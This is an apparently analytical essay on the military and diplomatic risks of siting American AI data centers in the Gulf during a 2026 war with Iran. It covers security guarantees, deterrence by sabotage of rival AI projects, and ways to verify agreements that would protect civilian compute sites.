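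Training is a poor fit for regions exposed to war because a replacement cluster is hard to find and training gains little from being near users. Brookings groups research with training, including the inference that researchers run on models under development, because attackers could interrupt the work and spies could steal valuable secrets. Military work could also turn a civilian site into a lawful target.

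A rule based on workloads would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both training and inference. A government that approved a site only for inference would need to check what the site was running, through inspections or reports from the operator. The United States could make such checks a condition of its chip export licenses, but a company short of computing power would still be tempted to use its newest cluster for training.

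Restricting the site to inference would also cost the owner money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a new cluster spends its first years mostly on training, which keeps the chips almost fully busy, and then moves to inference, which uses them less fully. A site limited to inference from the start might earn less during the years when its chips are worth the most. A drop of only 2 percent in total revenue would eliminate the UAE's financial lead, even without an attack. The remaining reasons to build there would be nearby customers, local data laws and good relations with Abu Dhabi, which justify a much smaller site than 5 gigawatts.

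## Does hosting foreign compute make a country safer or more exposed?

Hosting American data centers did not keep the UAE or Bahrain safe in 2026. The sites gave Iran extra targets, although Iran would probably have attacked both countries anyway because of their American bases. The war brought the United States and the UAE closer, but mainly because the UAE helped the American war effort.

### The case for compute as protection

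The argument that hosting foreign compute makes a country safer is modeled on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. According to the "silicon shield" theory, the United States would defend the island partly to keep those chips. Days before the war with Iran began, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations applied similar reasoning to the Gulf, calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. Gulf states hoped that becoming critical partners of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would lead Washington to back their security too. Semafor noted that the idea was untested.

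Kody McKinley, a veteran of American special operations, had made a related argument in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). He wrote that as the United States closed or merged military sites in the Middle East, American-backed data centers were taking over the "quiet work that bases once signaled". His argument was more about American influence than Gulf safety. Washington can attach conditions to chips and cloud access and cut off a partner that breaks them. He also warned that the data centers were targets.

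Gulf data centers are a weak parallel to Taiwan's chip factories. Nobody could quickly replace the factories, but a company that loses a Gulf cluster can eventually install new chips in Texas. China also buys Taiwanese chips, so an invasion would hurt its own industry, whereas Iran has no comparable need for American data centers in the Gulf. Even in Taiwan, nobody can show that the factories deter an invasion, because China may have other reasons for not invading.

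### The case for compute as a target

Joseph Farsakh described the opposite view in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He wrote that advisers to Gulf governments were asking whether siding with the United States had made their countries safer or made them targets. He pointed out that Iran had attacked the UAE, which had tied itself most closely to Israel, more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait.

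In *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026), Muhammad Saad describes the conditions for getting American chips as a loyalty test. The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and give up their stakes in Chinese technology. G42 then became one of only two non-American companies on the Revolutionary Guards' target list. Cutting Chinese ties may also have lost the UAE some protection, since Iran might have hesitated to hit a campus in which China had a stake.

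American data centers in the Gulf also give an enemy a way to hurt the United States without attacking its territory. Iran's drones can reach Abu Dhabi but not Texas. A strike on an American company's building in Abu Dhabi costs American investors money but puts much less pressure on a president to retaliate than a strike on an American city would.

Farsakh and Saad claim that Amazon's cloud was processing targeting data for American forces while hosting Gulf banks and public services. Saad bases this on reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud. But that cloud has data centers around the world, and UNIDIR found no public information on whether the sites Iran hit were contributing to military operations. The argument doesn't depend on this claim, because Iran only needed to associate the buildings with its enemy.

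### How the two arguments fared in 2026

The war was a hard test for the protection argument. A valuable American asset can deter an attacker only if the attacker fears bringing the United States into a war, but the United States was already bombing Iran when the first drones hit Amazon's buildings. The same asset might still discourage an attack in peacetime.

The target argument fits events better, but it explains only a small part of them. Iran targeted the UAE more than any other Gulf monarchy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). Iranian weapons or falling debris damaged Al Dhafra Air Base, the American consulate in Dubai, a gas plant, aluminum smelters and a generator at a nuclear power station, none of which has much to do with AI. The UAE also hosted Israeli soldiers operating an air defense battery, and it reportedly bombed Iranian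 energy sites. Saudi Arabia had AI plans on a similar scale, yet Iran hit it less. Qatar kept some distance from Washington and Israel, but the strikes on Ras Laffan were still among the most damaging of the war.

The UAE did gain easier access to AI chips from the war. On July 10 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive them without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The department cited the UAE's support for American security interests, including the war against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* cites *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that Sheikh Tahnoun and other Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began. The UAE had earned chips by giving military help, the reverse of Cook's theory that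 hosting chips would earn it such help.

Gulf rulers do not behave as if their security were assured. In September they met President Trump while he was considering whether to "annihilate" Iran's regime. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) describes them as afraid of both a wider war and weaker American protection. That month Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said of Iran that "geography leaves us no alternative to engagement", only weeks after the UAE had suspended all trade with the country.

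### What the United States has promised

Qatar has the most explicit American promise. After Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*. It commits the United States to treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as "a threat to the peace and security of the United States". The response may be diplomatic, economic or, "if necessary", military. The order also requires the United States to plan jointly with Qatar for responding to an attack.

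Trump's executive order vowing to defend Qatar gave it a guarantee that no Arab country had received before, according to CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, but the next president can easily reverse it. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and AP's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* (2025) called its weight unclear. It did not deter Iran from hitting Ras Laffan, which was plainly critical infrastructure, less than six months later. American forces were already fighting Iran, so nobody can tell whether the order changed how they responded.

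The United States has promised the UAE less in writing. Their defense cooperation agreement took effect in 2019 and runs for 15 years, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it is not a mutual defense treaty. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited and "reaffirmed the U.S. commitment to the security of the Emirates". Between the start of the war and the end of September, the administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the UAE worth about $8.6 billion, including a $4.5 billion long-range radar and $2.1 billion of equipment for stopping small drones.

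Saudi Arabia obtained a strategic defense agreement with the United States in 2025, though not the Senate-approved treaty it had long wanted. A 2023 agreement requires Bahrain and the United States to consult immediately if either is attacked or threatened.

None of the published promises mentions data centers. The Qatari order could cover one, since the American government counts information technology among its critical infrastructure sectors. But the order protects the critical infrastructure "of the State of Qatar", and it is unclear whether that includes a data center whose chips belong to an American company. Uncertainty about protection matters more in the UAE, which has the largest planned site and no such order.

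### What protection costs Washington

Brookings warns that if the United States comes to depend on training clusters abroad, it may have to make new commitments to defend them. The UAE buys its own weapons, so the main burdens on the United States are the interceptors and crews it sends and the risk of being drawn into another war.

Putting Kuwait's tankers under the American flag led the U.S. Navy into fighting Iran. G42 may be planning something similar. People familiar with its discussions told *The Wall Street Journal* that it intends to become an American company, owned mostly by American investors. That would give Washington more reason to defend the UAE-US AI Campus, but it would also give Iran more reason to attack it.

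Suppose the present war ends and Iran later destroys a building at Stargate UAE without killing anyone. An American president who retaliated could start a war over replaceable property. If the president did nothing, other allies might doubt American promises. The United States could avoid this choice by announcing beforehand that it won't protect data centers, but that might invite the attack. Washington has left the matter vague, which keeps its options open but makes it easier for Iran to misjudge the response.

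American dependence on foreign compute could also give the host influence over American policy. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible bargain in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology. In a dispute, the Emirati government might threaten to cut a cluster's power or ask for advanced fighter jets in return for keeping it running. Brookings notes that moving data centers elsewhere would be expensive, so this leverage would be hard to escape.

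The leverage Gulf states gain from hosting foreign compute is small for now, because the region has little of the world's AI compute and the United States can stop supplying the new chips a site there needs to stay competitive. That leverage would become a serious problem if one host held a large share of a leading company's training capacity.

### How distant data centers could widen a war

UNIDIR warns that when an army relies on data centers in neutral countries, its enemy may feel compelled to attack far from the fighting, which could bring those countries, and perhaps their allies, into the war.

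Cloud software can also move the danger from one country to another. Suppose an air force runs its targeting software in a Gulf data center, and the operator has set it to switch automatically to one in Europe if the first fails. An enemy that destroyed the Gulf site would then have to attack the European one to stop the software. The European government may not know the software is running there. McKinley recommends automatic switching to allied countries to keep services running. It does that, but it also spreads the risk of attack, so the receiving government should have to agree in advance.

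UNIDIR presents the danger to host countries as theoretical. An attacker has strong reasons not to make an enemy of the host, especially if the host belongs to a military alliance, and could try a cyberattack or diplomatic pressure instead. The Gulf strikes are only a partial example, because the UAE and Bahrain already hosted American forces. The danger would grow if armies came to need clusters so large that only a few countries had them.

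### Could threats of sabotage keep rival AI powers in check?

A state might also attack a data center in peacetime to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks can keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

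The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would regard a project to build it as a threat to their survival, because the first state to succeed could impose its will on every other state, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. The argument also assumes that spies can discover the project in time, that disabling it is much easier than protecting it, and that leaders on all sides know this. If so, no state should bid for dominance, because a rival would disable the project before it succeeded.

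States could escalate from spying to stealing model weights or secretly degrading a training run. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, followed by physical attacks on the same sites. The last step would be a wider conflict, with attacks on many data centers or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because hackers and insiders can do enough damage.

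They also think defending a project is nearly hopeless, because data centers above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building the largest ones underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The Gulf strikes support the claim that data centers are easy to damage, since cheap drones were enough. But the strikes are not evidence that threats of sabotage deter anyone, because Iran was retaliating in a war and Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud facilities.

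### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that red lines would have to be clear and rivals would have to be able to monitor them. It adds that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see and sabotage the work.

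Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that can distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They most fear AI that carries out AI research with no human involvement. Even with these measures, outsiders would find it hard to tell when a company had crossed this most important red line, from AI that assists its researchers to AI that replaces them.

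Dispersed computing would also make an attack harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better training methods to let many data centers work together on one training run. A state that wanted to hide a large run might spread it over sites of about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold as many chips as OpenAI was running in Abilene at the end of 2025, and an attacker would have to find and disable most of them.

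*Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared four months later, treats less centralized AI development as a problem for the far future that inspections by AI systems might solve. The cyberattacks it lists are a better answer, because corrupted data or software can ruin a training run wherever the chips are. Dispersal therefore protects much better against missiles than against hackers.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that any system of threats may include "someone who doesn't get the word", such as an officer who misses a warning or mistakes an accident for an attack. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what each side can do. If the rivals have not reduced the threat by then, escalation is quite plausible. But the paper acknowledges that an unrestrained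 AI race also risks escalation, and that deterrence could allow more time for safety research.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff should not last for decades. To limit the danger, they recommend relying on cyberattacks and building data centers far from cities. But cyberattacks work partly because the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, in which case it learns nothing about the attacker's resolve. If it discovers the attack, it may suspect sabotage behind every later failure.

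### How building abroad changes the threat

A Chinese missile attack on a data center in Texas would risk nuclear war, so the threat of one is hard to believe. Attacking an American cluster in Abu Dhabi would be less dangerous for the attacker, so that threat is more credible. The added credibility could strengthen deterrence, but the lower risk also makes an actual attack more likely, and an attack would endanger people living nearby in a country that is not part of the rivalry.

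Moving a project to the Gulf also increases the number of states that could attack it. By the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, a project is at risk if any capable rival considers it unacceptable. Few states could destroy a project in Texas by force, but Iran could destroy one in the Gulf, and it might do so for reasons unconnected with superintelligence. A company that moved its most advanced training there would therefore give Iran a chance to stop it.

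Stargate UAE's location adds a risk of misunderstanding, because a missile aimed at the cluster could look like an attack on nearby Al Dhafra Air Base. American commanders might then respond as if someone had tried to kill their troops. Putting the cluster far from both the city of Abu Dhabi and the base would reduce that risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their largest data centers, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, which are sensible defenses against Iranian drones. But if the UAE hosted a frontier training project, China might suspect that the United States was trying to put the project beyond China's reach. Using exposed sites only for inference would avoid most of this problem, provided that outsiders could verify that no training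 took place there.

### Agreements to leave data centers alone

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Both countries have a strong reason to keep their word, because an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the border. Two hostile states could make a similar agreement about civilian data centers, but they would not have this reason to keep it, since destroying a data center carries no such danger for the attacker.

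UNIDIR suggests using the Global Mechanism, a new United Nations forum on digital technology and security, to discuss how to protect infrastructure with both civilian and military users. UNIDIR is also working with the UN's human rights office on guidelines for companies that supply military AI. Both efforts mainly concern voluntary standards. UN members already have a voluntary norm against cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, but it does not cover drone attacks.

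An agreement to protect civilian sites would need a way to check that they stayed civilian. Scher and Thiergart studied a related problem, how governments could verify limits on AI development. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. Later, they could verify a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responded to signals from servers in known places. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

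Checking what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could record all the chips' work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it in a data center that both sides trusted. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any of the operator's code. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research.

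These checks could show that a site in the Gulf was not training a frontier model, which might reassure China. They would not satisfy Iran, because using a model to choose targets for an air force is inference, and it produces the same kind of traffic as answering a student's question. To show that a site had no military users, the operator would have to open its customer records to an inspector, or at least let an inspector confirm that its customers included no armed forces or their contractors. American companies would resist this, and the Pentagon might too.

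The UAE could still try a narrower deal, in which it reserves certain sites for civilian work, verified by neutral inspectors, and Iran promises not to attack them. The two countries' recent talks make this conceivable. But Iran now threatens data centers because of their value to the American economy, and certifying a site as purely commercial would not reduce that value.
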